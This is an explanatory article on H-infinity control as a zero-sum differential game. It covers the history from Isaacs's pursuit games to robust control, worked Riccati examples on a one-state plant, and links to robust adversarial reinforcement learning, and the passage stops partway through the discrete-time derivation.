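# H-infinity control as a dynamic game and its descendants in robust adversarial reinforcement learning

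## What do H-infinity control and adversarial training have in common?

H-infinity control and adversarial training use the same idea from game theory. The designer treats whatever is unknown about the world as an opponent's move, then looks for the behaviour that holds up best against that opponent's best move. H-infinity control, which engineers developed in the 1980s, is a method for designing feedback controllers, the devices or programs that hold an aircraft level or keep a reactor at its set temperature. It limits the harm that even the worst disturbance can do, in proportion to the disturbance's energy. Adversarial training in reinforcement learning came later. A learning agent, such as a simulated walking robot, practises against a second learner that pushes it off balance.

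### Systems, disturbances and feedback

Control theory describes a machine or process, called the plant, by its state x, the list of numbers that, together with the inputs, determines what happens next. A pendulum's state is its angle and angular speed. The controller sets the control input u, such as a motor's torque. The disturbance w contains the inputs the controller cannot set, and the performance output z contains the signals the designer wants to keep small. Usually z includes both the state and the control input, because a controller that needed unlimited fuel to hold the state still would be of little use.

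*Feedback Control Theory* (Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum, 1990) illustrates these ideas with the Keck telescope in Hawaii, whose 10-metre mirror consists of 36 hexagonal segments. Pistons behind the segments supply the control input u, and sensors in the gaps measure how far neighbouring segments are out of line. The disturbances include gusts of wind and the changing pull of gravity on the mirror as the telescope turns to follow a star. Nobody can specify in advance what the pistons should do all night, so the controller uses feedback, computing u from the sensor readings.

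A system is stable if its state returns to rest after a disturbance. Feedback can stabilize an unstable system, but if chosen badly it can also destabilize a stable one. The designer has to choose the feedback using a model, and no model is exact. Doyle and colleagues attribute the uncertainty to unpredictable inputs and unpredictable dynamics, and argue that a useful theory of design must include both explicitly. They concede that some "leap of faith" remains even then.

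### Energy and gain

Saying that a disturbance has a small effect requires a way to measure the size of a signal. H-infinity control usually defines the size of a signal w, written ‖w‖, as the square root of its energy. The energy is the integral of the squared signal over all time. It is called energy because, if the signal is the current through a one-ohm resistor, the integral is the energy that the resistor dissipates.

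The gain of a system is the ratio of its output's size to its input's size. Most systems have a higher gain at some frequencies than at others. A bridge, for example, may barely move under a slow push or a fast rattle but sway badly at a frequency in between. The H-infinity norm of a stable linear system is the largest gain that any disturbance of finite energy can produce. *Control Theory Tutorial* (Frank, 2018) describes the same number as the system's peak amplification of sine waves across all frequencies.

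A controller achieves the attenuation level γ if, starting from rest,

∫|z|² dt ≤ γ² ∫|w|² dt

for every disturbance w of finite energy. The square appears because γ bounds the ratio of sizes, and energy is size squared. No probabilities enter the condition, so the designer need not guess which disturbances are likely.

### A plant with one state

The smallest useful example has a single number as its state:

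x' = x + u + w, with z = (x, u).

Here x' is the rate of change of x. Without control or disturbance, the state grows like eᵗ, so any deviation doubles about every 0.7 units of time. As Frank points out for this plant, the output then has infinite energy, so a cost that measures energy is useless until something stabilizes the system.

Now let the controller push back in proportion to the state, u = −kx. The equation becomes

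x' = −(k − 1)x + w.

With no disturbance, x(t) = x(0)e^(−(k−1)t). This decays to zero, making the closed loop stable, exactly when k > 1.

The worst-case gain takes only a few more lines. Multiply the equation by x. The left side becomes half the rate of change of x², and integrating from rest at time 0 up to time T gives

½x(T)² = −(k − 1)∫x² dt + ∫xw dt.

The left side cannot be negative, so (k − 1)∫x² dt is at most ∫xw dt. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, ∫xw dt is at most ‖x‖‖w‖. Dividing by ‖x‖ leaves ‖x‖ ≤ ‖w‖/(k − 1). Since z = (x, −kx), its size is √(1 + k²) times the size of x, and therefore

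‖z‖ ≤ [√(1 + k²)/(k − 1)] ‖w‖.

A constant disturbance of size 1 comes arbitrarily close to this bound if it lasts long enough. The state settles at 1/(k − 1), and the start-up period matters less the longer the disturbance lasts. The H-infinity norm of the closed loop is therefore exactly √(1 + k²)/(k − 1), and long, constant disturbances are the worst case for this plant.

### Average case and worst case

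The older and more common way to choose k is to minimize an average. The linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR, minimizes a quadratic cost, here the integral of x² + u². *Towards a Theoretical Foundation of Policy Optimization for Learning Control Policies* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes its two usual versions, one that averages the cost over random starting states and another that adds random noise at every moment and minimizes the long-run average cost per unit of time. H-infinity control keeps the quadratic cost but replaces the random noise with the worst disturbance whose energy is at most 1.

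The one-state plant shows how much the two criteria can differ. If w is white noise (equal power at all frequencies) of unit intensity, the long-run average of x² is 1/(2(k − 1)), and the average of x² + u² is (1 + k²)/(2(k − 1)). The table compares this last average with the worst-case gain.

| Feedback gain k | Average cost under white noise | Worst-case gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.25 | 3.61 |
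| 2 | 2.50 | 2.24 |
| 2.41 | 2.41 | 1.85 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 1.58 |
| 5 | 3.25 | 1.27 |
| 10 | 5.61 | 1.12 |

The average cost is lowest at k = 1 + √2, about 2.41, which is the LQR solution, while the worst-case gain keeps falling towards 1 as k grows, without reaching it. A larger k resists slow disturbances better, and these determine the worst case. But it also makes the controller react more strongly to fast disturbances, which raises the average cost because white noise contains many of them.

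One objection to worst-case design is that natural disturbances, such as wind, are not chosen to exploit a controller's weak points. Simulations in *Optimal feedback solutions to the disturbance attenuation regulator* (Rawlings and Mannini, 2025) give this objection some support. LQR did better than a worst-case controller in 70.1% of cases on a model of a car's suspension, with road disturbances such as bumps, steps and ramps, and in 69.9% of cases on a model of a chemical reactor. However, no opponent chose those disturbances, and a designer picks the worst-case controller to protect against rare, severe cases. Whether that protection justifies the loss of performance in other cases depends on how bad the rare cases are and how well anyone can predict them.

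### The game behind the worst case

Worst-case design is a zero-sum game, meaning that one player's loss is the other's gain. The controller picks u to make the cost small, while the disturbance player, or adversary, picks w to make it large.

Who moves first can matter a great deal. Suppose the controller picks a number u and the adversary picks a number w, both between −1 and 1, and the cost is (u + w)². If the adversary has to commit first, the controller answers with u = −w and the cost is 0. Mathematicians call this case "max min", with the player who moves second on the inside. If the controller has to commit first, its safest choice is u = 0, the adversary answers with w = 1 or w = −1, and the cost is 1. This is "min max". It can never be smaller than "max min", because knowing the other player's choice before moving is never a disadvantage.

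The order stops mattering when the game has a saddle point, a pair of choices u\* and w\* from which neither player gains by deviating alone. LaValle, in *Saddle points*, writes the condition for a cost L as

L(u\*, w) ≤ L(u\*, w\*) ≤ L(u, w\*) for all u and w.

The number in the middle is then the value of the game, because the controller can hold its loss to at most that number and the adversary can force the loss to be at least that much.

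Charging the adversary for its disturbance can create a saddle point where there was none. Remove the limits on u and w, count the controller's effort as part of the cost, and make the adversary pay γ² per unit of squared disturbance:

L(u, w) = (u + w)² + u² − γ²w².

If γ is greater than 1, the penalty eventually outweighs anything the adversary gains from a large w, and u = w = 0 is a saddle point with value 0. At γ = 0.9, the penalty is too small to stop an adversary that moves second from increasing the objective without limit. An adversary that moves first still gains nothing, because the controller replies with u = −w/2. H-infinity control uses the same penalty, scaled by the attenuation level γ, in a game that unfolds over time.

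In such a dynamic game, the players choose strategies, which are rules like u = −kx that turn the current state into a move. The game must also specify whether the players alternate or move at the same time. *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (2025), which applies the game to the control of a quadrotor drone, distinguishes the two kinds of game and mainly studies the simultaneous kind.

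Games without a saddle point are also harder to search. Rawlings and Mannini recall a 1968 warning from the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen that a global "min max" solution need not be a local one, although global minima and global saddle points are also local ones. A method that improves its answer in small steps can therefore move away from the right answer after reaching it.

### Reinforcement learning

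Reinforcement learning works by small steps of this kind. Its usual setting is the Markov decision process, in which an agent observes the state at each time step and takes an action, and the environment returns a reward and moves to a new state. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The standard goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, often with later rewards discounted by a factor λ per time step. With λ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 time steps counts for 0.86.

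Much of reinforcement learning is control theory under different names. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) equates the environment with the plant, the agent with the controller, and actions with control inputs, while rewards take the place of costs. The practical difference is that the agent typically has no model of the environment and has to learn from trials.

In policy-gradient training, a common way to learn, the programmer writes the policy as a formula with adjustable parameters, often the weights of a neural network. The algorithm runs the policy, estimates how the total reward would change if each parameter changed slightly, moves all the parameters a little in the direction of improvement, and repeats. For the one-state plant, the only parameter is k. At k = 2, the average cost from the table has slope −0.5, so a step size of 0.1 moves k to 2.05, and later steps move it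 towards 2.41. In practice, the algorithm has no formula for the slope and must estimate it from noisy runs. It must also start with feedback that stabilizes the plant, because, as Hu and colleagues note, the cost is well defined only for such feedback.

Expected reward is an average-case criterion, like the LQR cost, and has the same weakness. A policy can score well on average over its training conditions and still fail when the friction changes. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, defines robust reinforcement learning as maximizing the agent's return under the worst perturbation in some set, where a perturbation may alter the rewards or how the state evolves.

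### One idea, two kinds of opponent

An adversary that applies forces to a system can also represent errors in the designer's model. Suppose the designer believes the plant is x' = x + u, but the true plant is x' = 1.2x + u. The error is equivalent to a disturbance w = 0.2x acting on the believed plant. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) rely on the same observation in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, where they train an agent against a learned adversary. Extra friction, for example, acts like a force against the direction of motion. They credit H-infinity control as their inspiration and cite Tamer Başar and Pierre Bernhard's book, which treats it as a game. The book's opening chapter, *A General Introduction to Minimax (H∞-Optimal) Designs* (2008), presents the problem as controlling a whole family of plants under many kinds of disturbance. It describes a minimax controller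 as one that minimizes a performance index while the disturbances or parameter variations maximize that same index.

The two methods differ in how they find the opponent. For a linear system with a quadratic cost, solving a single Riccati matrix equation gives both the controller and the worst disturbance, and the resulting bound covers every disturbance of finite energy. In adversarial training, the opponent is usually a neural network that learns by trial and error, and the agent meets only the attacks that network finds. In *Taming the Adversary*, Lee and Lee (2026) train both players on a ratio of accumulated cost to accumulated squared disturbance, which they take from the H-infinity norm. But they compute the ratio for one particular adversary rather than for the worst possible disturbance, and they state that their method gives no formal H-infinity guarantee.

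## How did pursuit games become a method of control design?

The game behind H-infinity control began as a military problem. In 1948 the mathematician Rufus Isaacs joined the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that then worked mainly for the US Air Force. His colleagues were proposing steering rules for a missile chasing an aircraft, but MacTutor's *Rufus Philip Isaacs* recounts that each rule failed against some manoeuvre by the aircraft. Isaacs concluded that nobody could find the best pursuit without also considering the best evasion, which made pursuit a problem in game theory.

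Rufus Isaacs set out his ideas on pursuit games in a RAND report of November 1951, *Games of Pursuit*. Fellow mathematicians told him that the work was too hard or not rigorous, and a journal rejected it. According to *Rufus Philip Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games* (Breitner, 2003), he summarized his theory in four RAND memoranda around the end of 1954 but published none of it outside RAND until his 1965 book, *Differential Games*. In a differential game, the players' moves enter a differential equation, so both players act on the state continuously.

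### The homicidal chauffeur

Isaacs's best-known example is the homicidal chauffeur, in which a driver tries to run over a pedestrian in a large, empty car park. The car is faster, but the pedestrian can change direction instantly. In units where the car's speed and minimum turning radius are both 1, the pedestrian runs at speed μ < 1, and the driver wins by coming within a distance l of the pedestrian.

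Five numbers describe the two positions and the car's heading. Only the pedestrian's position relative to the car matters, however, so Mahapatra, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Deception in Asymmetric Information Homicidal Chauffeur Game*, follow Isaacs in using two: the pedestrian's distance x to the right of the car and distance y ahead of it. These change as

x' = −yu + μ sin ψ

y' = xu − 1 + μ cos ψ,

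where u is the driver's steering, from −1 (hard left) to 1 (hard right), and ψ is the direction in which the pedestrian runs, relative to the car's heading. The −1 comes from the car's forward motion.

A pedestrian in front of the car can only delay being hit by running away, but one who starts behind it has a better option. *The Homicidal Chauffeur Problem*, in the newsletter The Magnet, quotes Isaacs's 1951 account of this second case. The driver first heads away to gain room, and the pedestrian runs after the car to stay inside its turning circle. When the driver swerves back, the pedestrian turns and flees.

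### Games of kind and games of degree

Isaacs separated two questions about such a chase: whether the driver can force a capture, which he called a game of kind, and how long the capture takes if both sides play as well as possible, which he called a game of degree.

In a game of kind, every starting position is either capturable or safe, and Isaacs called the boundary between the two regions a barrier. Bernhard (2015), in *Pursuit-Evasion Games and Zero-sum Two-person Differential Games*, describes the barrier as semipermeable: the pursuer can stop the state from crossing to the safe side, and the evader can stop it from crossing back. For the chauffeur, the barrier can be worked out exactly. Robertson, in *The Homicidal Chauffeur and Other Games*, traces the path on which the pedestrian just grazes the circle of capture. If that path meets the line straight ahead of the car, it closes off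 a limited danger zone, and a pedestrian who starts outside the zone escapes. If it misses the line, no start is safe, although the driver may have to retreat and come back. Capture is certain when

l > √(1 − μ²) + μ arcsin μ − 1.

To catch a pedestrian who runs at half its speed, a car needs a capture distance of more than 0.128 times its turning radius, which is 0.77 metres for a turning radius of 6 metres. If the pedestrian runs at 90% of the car's speed, the distance for the same car rises to 2.7 metres.

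To solve the game of degree, Isaacs worked backwards from the moment of capture. Let V be the value, here the time to capture under best play. Over any short interval of best play, V must fall by exactly the time that passes. Isaacs called this the tenet of transition, and control theorists know it as Richard Bellman's principle of optimality. For a general game with dynamics x' = f(x, u, w) and a cost that builds up at the rate L(x, u, w), it leads to

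∂V/∂t + min over u, max over w of [L + ∇V · f] = 0,

where ∇V lists the rates at which V changes with each component of the state. This is Isaacs's equation, also called the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation. In the chauffeur's game, L is 1 and V does not depend on t.

### Who moves first, and what is a strategy?

The equation takes the minimum and maximum in a fixed order, although the players move simultaneously. Isaacs's condition is that both orders give the same value for the quantity in brackets, for every state and every possible ∇V. Neither player then gains from seeing the other's move at that instant. The chauffeur's game satisfies the condition because u and ψ appear in separate terms. A running cost of (u + w)², as in the earlier example where the order of moves mattered, can violate it because its expansion contains the term 2uw. For the one-state plant x' = x + u + w with the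 H-infinity cost x² + u² − γ²w², the condition holds because no term contains both u and w.

Defining a feedback strategy caused more trouble. In the chauffeur's game, when the pedestrian is far enough directly behind the car, hard left and hard right are equally good, and the driver's best choice switches as the pedestrian crosses that line. The best steering rule therefore has a jump in it, and a differential equation with a jump may have no solution. For example, if a rule moves x at velocity −1 whenever x ≥ 0 and at velocity +1 whenever x < 0, a state that starts at x = 0 cannot stay there, and a move to either side contradicts the rule. Allowing only continuous rules would avoid the problem, but would also exclude the best play in many games.

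Several mathematicians found ways round this. One was to define a strategy as a response to the opponent's moves so far, with no foresight of later ones. Bernhard reports that a large class of games has a value under this definition. Proving that a value exists does not provide a way to compute it, however, and he sees no practical method for games with more than three or four state variables, unless the game is linear-quadratic. Even the chauffeur game, which has only two, occupied researchers for years. *An Introduction to Pursuit-evasion Differential Games* (2020) describes how Antony Merz, in a doctoral thesis on the problem, found two further kinds of curve at which the best play changes.

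### Nature as the opponent

In the preface to his book, Isaacs described control theory as essentially the theory of one-player differential games, and remarked that adding an opponent turns a control problem into a game (MacTutor's *Reviews of Isaacs' Differential Games* reproduces the preface). Hans Witsenhausen, reviewing the book in 1966, thought it timely because of "promising new applications in control theory".

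In those applications the opponent was nature. Peter Dorato and Rudolf Drenick used game theory in 1966 to look for controllers insensitive to errors in the plant model. Witsenhausen (1968), in *A minimax control problem for sampled linear systems*, put fixed bounds on both the control and the disturbance and let the controller measure the state only at set times. He called the highest cost an allowed disturbance could cause the "guaranteed performance" of a control law, and looked for the law that minimizes this cost.

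A two-step example shows why the control law has to use feedback. The next state is x + u + w, where the control u is between −1 and 1 and the disturbance w is between −0.5 and 0.5. The state starts at x = 0, and the cost is its distance from 0 after two steps. If the controller fixes both moves in advance, the two disturbances can add up, so it can only guarantee a distance of at most 1. A controller that sees the state after the first step can cancel the first disturbance and guarantee a distance of at most 0.5.

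Dynamic programming finds control laws by solving the last step for every possible state, then the step before it, and so on back to the start. Bertsekas (1971), in *Control of uncertain systems with a set-membership description of the uncertainty*, described the unknown quantities by sets instead of probabilities. In 1973, he and his thesis supervisor, Ian Rhodes, extended the method to controllers that cannot measure the whole state. In some of these problems, the controller needs to track only the set of states consistent with its measurements.

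The obstacle was computation. With 100 grid points per variable, a plant with six state variables has 10¹² states to tabulate at every step. A minimax principle that replaced the table with conditions along a single path would have greatly reduced the work, but Witsenhausen reported that such a principle is generally incorrect for his class of problems. Başar and Bernhard attribute the lack of general design methods to the immaturity of differential game theory in the 1960s, particularly in its treatment of what each player knows.

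### The missing margins of LQG

Most designers meanwhile treated disturbances as random. Their standard method was linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, which combines the LQR feedback with a Kalman filter, an algorithm that estimates the state from noisy measurements. LQG is optimal if the model is right. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, recall that when engineers tried LQG on a Trident submarine, the controller made the vessel surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas.

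A stability margin is how far the plant can depart from the model before the loop becomes unstable. LQR has generous margins when the controller measures the whole state. Safonov and Fan describe a 1975 proof that the loop stays stable if the control inputs act at half their modelled strength or more. It was natural to hope that LQG had a similar guarantee.

Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, ended that hope in a paper whose entire abstract reads "There are none." His counterexample has two states:

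x₁' = x₁ + x₂ + w, x₂' = x₂ + m·u + w.

The controller measures only x₁, with noise, and its design assumes that the actuator strength m is 1. Let q be the weight on (x₁ + x₂)² in the cost, and σ the assumed intensity of the disturbance. The loop is unstable once m exceeds

1 + 1/[(2 + √(4 + q))(2 + √(4 + σ))].

For q = σ = 1 the limit is 1.056, so an actuator 6% stronger than expected destabilizes the system. For q = σ = 1000, one that is 0.1% stronger is enough. Doyle noted that designers had often raised these two settings because they believed this made their controllers less sensitive.

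Doyle's example shows that LQG control does not guarantee good margins, but many individual LQG designs have them. If the disturbance enters the same plant only through the same channel as the control input, and the filter's designer assumes it is very strong, the design recovers nearly all of the LQR margins. Doyle suggested adding fictitious noise to the filter design, and otherwise advised engineers to test each controller's margins.

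### Zames and the worst frequency

George Zames wanted a theory that dealt with uncertainty from the start. In *Feedback and Optimal Sensitivity* (1981), he objected that LQG and related methods assume a single known power spectrum for the disturbance, while engineers often know only a set to which it belongs. In audio design, for example, the disturbance may be any of many narrow-band signals between 20 Hz and 20 kHz. He proposed minimizing the worst amplification over the whole set.

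Zames started with the sensitivity S, the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance at the plant's output. It varies with frequency, and a value of 0.1 means a tenfold reduction. The peak of |S| alone is a poor criterion because no physical plant responds to extremely fast signals. S therefore approaches 1 at high frequencies whatever the controller does, and the peak can't fall below 1, its value without feedback. Zames instead multiplied S by a weight W that is large at the frequencies that matter, and minimized the peak of |WS|, which is the H-infinity norm of WS.

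Zames also identified a limit on what feedback can achieve. Some plants first respond in the wrong direction, as an aircraft may dip before it climbs. Such a plant has a zero in the right half-plane, meaning its transfer function, which relates input to output, is zero at some positive number z. Feedback through the plant has no effect there, so S(z) = 1, and the peak of |WS| cannot fall below |W(z)|. With the weight W(s) = 1/(1 + s), the peak is 1 for a stable plant without feedback. Feedback can lower it to about 0.09 if the zero is at z = 10, but only to about 0.91 if it is at z = 0.1. He showed that if the plant has no such zeros and the model is exact, feedback can make the weighted sensitivity as small as the designer likes.

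*Feedback, minimax sensitivity, and optimal robustness* (Zames and Francis, 1983) used frequency responses, and the "minimax" in its title referred to minimizing a peak over frequencies. It did not yet include an opponent who observed the state and chose a move.

### The opponent in the Riccati equation

In 1965 Yu-Chi Ho, Arthur Bryson and Sheldon Baron simplified missile pursuit to a game suitable for control design, with a linear system and a quadratic cost. The cost penalizes each player's effort, just as the cost in H-infinity control penalizes the adversary's. Games of this form can be solved with a Riccati equation, without tabulating a grid of states. The best strategies are linear in the state, so the jumps that troubled Isaacs do not arise.

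Safonov and Fan trace a direct line from pursuit games to robust control. In 1967 Juraj Medanić applied linear-quadratic games to controllers that tolerate uncertainty, and in 1977 Ho and Evangelos Mageirou built a design theory on his results. Safonov and Fan say this theory was already the game-theoretic approach to H-infinity control, four years before Zames's paper, and that others rediscovered it a decade later.

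Control theorists made the rediscovery while looking for an easier way to compute H-infinity controllers. In 1987, Ian Petersen showed that a single Riccati equation yields a state feedback with a chosen attenuation level. In 1989, Doyle, Keith Glover, Pramod Khargonekar and Bruce Francis published the solution for controllers with incomplete or noisy measurements. It made H-infinity design about as easy to carry out as LQG, because it needs only two Riccati equations, one for control and one for estimation, and the controller has no more states than the plant model.

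For the one-state plant, the LQR and H-infinity equations are

2P − P² + 1 = 0 (LQR)

2P − P² + P²/γ² + 1 = 0 (H-infinity).

The term −P² comes from the controller's ability to lower the cost. The extra term has the opposite sign and is what a second player would contribute by trying to raise the cost while being penalized γ² per unit of energy. In larger plants both terms are matrices, and their difference can be positive in some directions of the state space and negative in others. The LQR equation has no such sign-indefinite term, but it was familiar from linear-quadratic pursuit games.

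As γ grows, the opponent's term in the one-state equation shrinks toward zero and P approaches the LQR value, 1 + √2. When γ is 1 or less, the opponent's term cancels or outweighs the controller's, and no positive P solves the equation. This agrees with the earlier calculations for this plant, in which no feedback gain k brought the worst-case gain down to 1.

### The game as the starting point

Başar and Bernhard both came to H-infinity control from differential games. Bernhard had systematized much of the theory of the surfaces where the best play changes, and Başar had studied how a game's solution depends on the players' information. Their *H∞-optimal control and related minimax design problems* (1991) defined the design problem as a game, so a designer can set up the game first and derive the Riccati equations from it.

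The game formulation unified cases that had needed separate arguments. It covers continuous and discrete time, and controllers that receive the full state, delayed or sampled values of it, or noisy measurements. Each kind of information defines a different game, with its own optimal attenuation level γ\*. The second edition of Başar and Bernhard's book (1995) treats nonlinear systems as well as linear ones.

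## How is the H-infinity game solved?

When the system is linear and the controller measures the full state, a single Riccati equation gives both players' strategies. If the equation has no suitable solution at a level γ, no controller achieves that level.

### From a bound to a game

With everything on one side, the condition for achieving the level γ from rest reads

J = ∫(|z|² − γ²|w|²) dt ≤ 0 for every w.

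J is the objective of the soft-constrained game, where only a penalty of γ² per unit of energy restrains the adversary. Bernhard (2015), in *Linear Quadratic Zero-Sum Two-Person Differential Games*, points out that fixing γ first makes the problem tractable. The designer then checks whether some controller can keep J at or below zero, and repeats the check for other values of γ.

Under a linear controller that starts from rest, the largest J the adversary can reach is either zero or infinity. It can always get zero by doing nothing. If some disturbance makes J positive, doubling that disturbance doubles the state, the control and the output, which quadruples J. By doubling repeatedly, the adversary can make J as large as it likes.

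### Completing the square

Write the plant as

x' = Ax + Bu + Dw, with |z|² = xᵀQx + |u|².

The matrices A, B and D describe how the current state, the control and the disturbance affect how the state changes. Q contains the weights on the state, and ᵀ denotes the transpose. Doubling the starting state and both players' signals quadruples J, so a natural guess is that the value of the game is quadratic in the starting state, V(x) = xᵀPx for some symmetric matrix P.

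To find P, differentiate xᵀPx along any path of the system:

d/dt(xᵀPx) = xᵀ(AᵀP + PA)x + 2uᵀBᵀPx + 2wᵀDᵀPx.

Now add the running cost xᵀQx + |u|² − γ²|w|² to both sides and collect each player's terms into a square:

|u|² + 2uᵀBᵀPx = |u + BᵀPx|² − xᵀPBBᵀPx

−γ²|w|² + 2wᵀDᵀPx = −γ²|w − γ⁻²DᵀPx|² + γ⁻²xᵀPDDᵀPx.

Apart from the two squares, every remaining term has the form xᵀ(…)x. These terms cancel if P satisfies the Riccati equation

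AᵀP + PA + Q − PBBᵀP + γ⁻²PDDᵀP = 0.

Integrating from time 0 to time T then leaves

J = x(0)ᵀPx(0) − x(T)ᵀPx(T) + ∫|u − u\*|² dt − γ²∫|w − w\*|² dt,

where u\* = −BᵀPx and w\* = γ⁻²DᵀPx.

This identity holds for any u and w, and it gives both players' strategies. If the controller plays u\*, the first integral vanishes. If P is also nonnegative, meaning that xᵀPx is never negative, the terms after x(0)ᵀPx(0) cannot raise J. The controller therefore loses no more than x(0)ᵀPx(0), which is zero when the system starts from rest, as the required bound demands. If the adversary plays w\*, the second integral vanishes and any departure from u\* adds to the cost. If the state also decays to zero, the adversary guarantees a cost of at least x(0)ᵀPx(0).

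Showing that the controller works takes little more than completing the square. *Game theoretic approach to H control for time-varying systems*, which extends the method to plants that change over time, describes the mathematics behind its sufficient conditions in the same way.

### The one-state plant

For the earlier plant x' = x + u + w with z = (x, u), all the matrices are equal to 1 and the Riccati equation reduces to the one already given:

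2p + 1 − p²(1 − 1/γ²) = 0.

Its positive solution, which exists only for γ > 1, is

p = [1 + √(2 − 1/γ²)] / (1 − 1/γ²).

The controller plays u = −px, so its feedback gain is k = p. The adversary plays w = px/γ², which pushes the state further from zero. The last column of the table gives the actual worst-case gain for each k, computed from the formula √(1 + k²)/(k − 1) derived earlier.

| Level γ | Controller's gain k = p | Adversary's gain p/γ² | Actual worst-case gain |
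|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 2.41 | 0 | 1.848 |
| 2 | 3.10 | 0.77 | 1.552 |
| 1.2 | 7.01 | 4.87 | 1.178 |
| 1.05 | 22.0 | 20.0 | 1.049 |

When γ is infinite, the gain k equals the LQR gain. Doyle, Glover, Khargonekar and colleagues (1989) note the same limit for larger plants in *State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems*. As γ approaches its optimal level, γ\* = 1, k grows without bound, roughly like 1/(γ − 1).

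The controller designed for γ = 2 has feedback gain k = 3.10 and a worst-case disturbance gain of 1.55, well below the bound of 2. A feedback gain of k = 2.22 would be enough to meet the bound from rest, but the game also compares controllers from other starting states. From x(0) = 1, the adversary can push J up to 4.86 against k = 2.22, but only to 3.10 against k = 3.10.

When both players use their best strategies, the state obeys x' = −√(2 − 1/γ²) x. At γ = 2, the state still decays to zero under the worst disturbance, but at a rate of 1.32 per unit of time, compared with 2.10 when the adversary does nothing.

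### Which solution is the right one?

A Riccati equation can have several solutions. Consider a plant that is stable without control, x' = −x + u + w, with the same output z. Its equation is

−2p + 1 − p²(1 − 1/γ²) = 0,

and at γ = 0.9 it has two positive solutions, 0.53 and 7.99. With p = 0.53, the state decays at a rate of 0.87 under both players' strategies. With p = 7.99, it grows at the same rate. The smaller solution is the right one, and in general, as Bernhard states, the controller needs the smallest positive definite solution (one for which xᵀPx is positive whenever x is not zero).

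As γ decreases, the two solutions move closer until they meet at p = 1 when γ = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. Below that level there is no real solution, so this plant has γ\* ≈ 0.71 and reaches it with the modest gain k = 1. The gain grows without bound near γ\* only for some plants, such as the unstable one above.

For larger plants, software finds P from the eigenvalues of a matrix built from four blocks, called the Hamiltonian matrix:

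| | |
|---|---|
| A | γ⁻²DDᵀ − BBᵀ |
| −Q | −Aᵀ |

If no eigenvalue lies on the imaginary axis, exactly half of them have negative real parts. *Theory of Robust Control* describes the usual procedure for a closely related equation. The first step is to find a basis for the subspace belonging to the eigenvalues with negative real parts. The basis vectors form the columns of a matrix, which is split into an upper block U and a lower block V. Then P = VU⁻¹.

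In the H-infinity game, U may not be invertible, and if it is, the resulting P may not be nonnegative, so Doyle and colleagues check both conditions. For the unstable one-state plant, the eigenvalues are ±√(2 − 1/γ²), which stay off the imaginary axis for every γ above 0.71. But at γ = 0.9 the procedure returns p = −7.99, and the feedback u = 7.99x would drive the state away from zero. A program that checked only the eigenvalues would report a γ\* of 0.71 for this plant instead of 1.

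### Searching for the optimal level

The test checks one value of γ at a time. If a value passes, every larger value passes too, because a larger γ penalizes disturbances more heavily, which cannot help the adversary. A program can therefore approximate γ\* by bisection, as lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) describe. It starts with one value that fails and one that passes, tests the midpoint, and replaces whichever value had the same result. It repeats this until the two values are close enough, then designs the controller for the larger one.

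For the unstable one-state plant, bisection starts with γ between 0 and 2. The first test, at γ = 1, fails, and the next three, at 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125, succeed. After ten tests the interval is 0.002 wide, but the controller at its upper end has a gain of more than 500. Stopping sooner would sacrifice little performance, since a gain of 22 already achieves γ = 1.05.

Doyle and colleagues regard the search as unavoidable. Even with no controller to design, computing a system's H-infinity norm takes a search, whereas the LQR-type average cost comes from solving a linear equation once. Their main theorems cover only controllers for a level slightly above γ\*, because they find optimal controllers harder to characterize.

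### Finite horizons and conjugate points

If the game ends at a fixed time T, the value depends on how much time remains, and P changes with time. It starts from the weight on the final state and evolves backwards according to

−dP/dt = AᵀP + PA + Q − PBBᵀP + γ⁻²PDDᵀP.

For the unstable one-state plant with no weight on the final state, let s be the time remaining. Then p starts at 0 and obeys

dp/ds = 1 + 2p − p²(1 − 1/γ²).

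At γ = 2, p rises and levels off at 3.10, the solution for an infinite horizon. At γ = 1, p equals (e²ˢ − 1)/2, which is finite for every horizon but never levels off. At γ = 0.9, p reaches infinity at s = 1.55, and at γ = 0.5, at s = 0.68.

A time at which P becomes infinite in this way is called a conjugate point. In this example, an adversary with more time than that can make J arbitrarily large, while one with less time cannot do enough damage to exceed the penalty on its disturbance. The optimal level therefore depends on the horizon: it is 0.5 for a game that lasts 0.68 time units and 0.9 for one that lasts 1.55, and it approaches 1 as the game gets longer.

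A conjugate point usually means that the controller has lost. There is an exception, which Bernhard, in *Linear-Quadratic, Two-Person, Zero-Sum Differential Games* (1979), illustrated with a game in which the players' strengths change over time:

x' = (2 − t)u + tw, J = ½x(2)² + ∫(u² − w²) dt, for t from 0 to 2.

The controller is stronger before t = 1 and the adversary is stronger afterwards. The Riccati equation has the solution P = 1/[2(1 − t)²], which is infinite at t = 1 but positive on both sides. Substituting the two strategies gives x' = −2x/(1 − t), so the state follows x(0)(1 − t)² and reaches zero exactly when the adversary becomes stronger. The feedback gain grows without limit near t = 1, but the state shrinks fast enough to keep the control bounded. The control is u = −(2 − t)x(0)/2, and its magnitude never exceeds that of the starting state.

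Bernhard called such a conjugate point even, and proved that a saddle point can still exist when one occurs. A finite P throughout the game is therefore sufficient for a saddle point but not necessary. Conjugate points of this kind are rare because they require a precise coincidence in the plant and the weights. In the example, a slight change in the weight on the final state would remove the even conjugate point.

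### The game in discrete time

A digital controller acts in steps. Let the plant be

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t),

with a cost of xᵀQx + uᵀRu − γ²|w|² at each step, where R contains the weights on the control. Suppose the value from the next step onwards is xᵀPx. If the controller has chosen u, the state would move to y = Ax + Bu without a disturbance. The adversary then picks w to maximize

(y + w)ᵀP(y + w) − γ²|w|².

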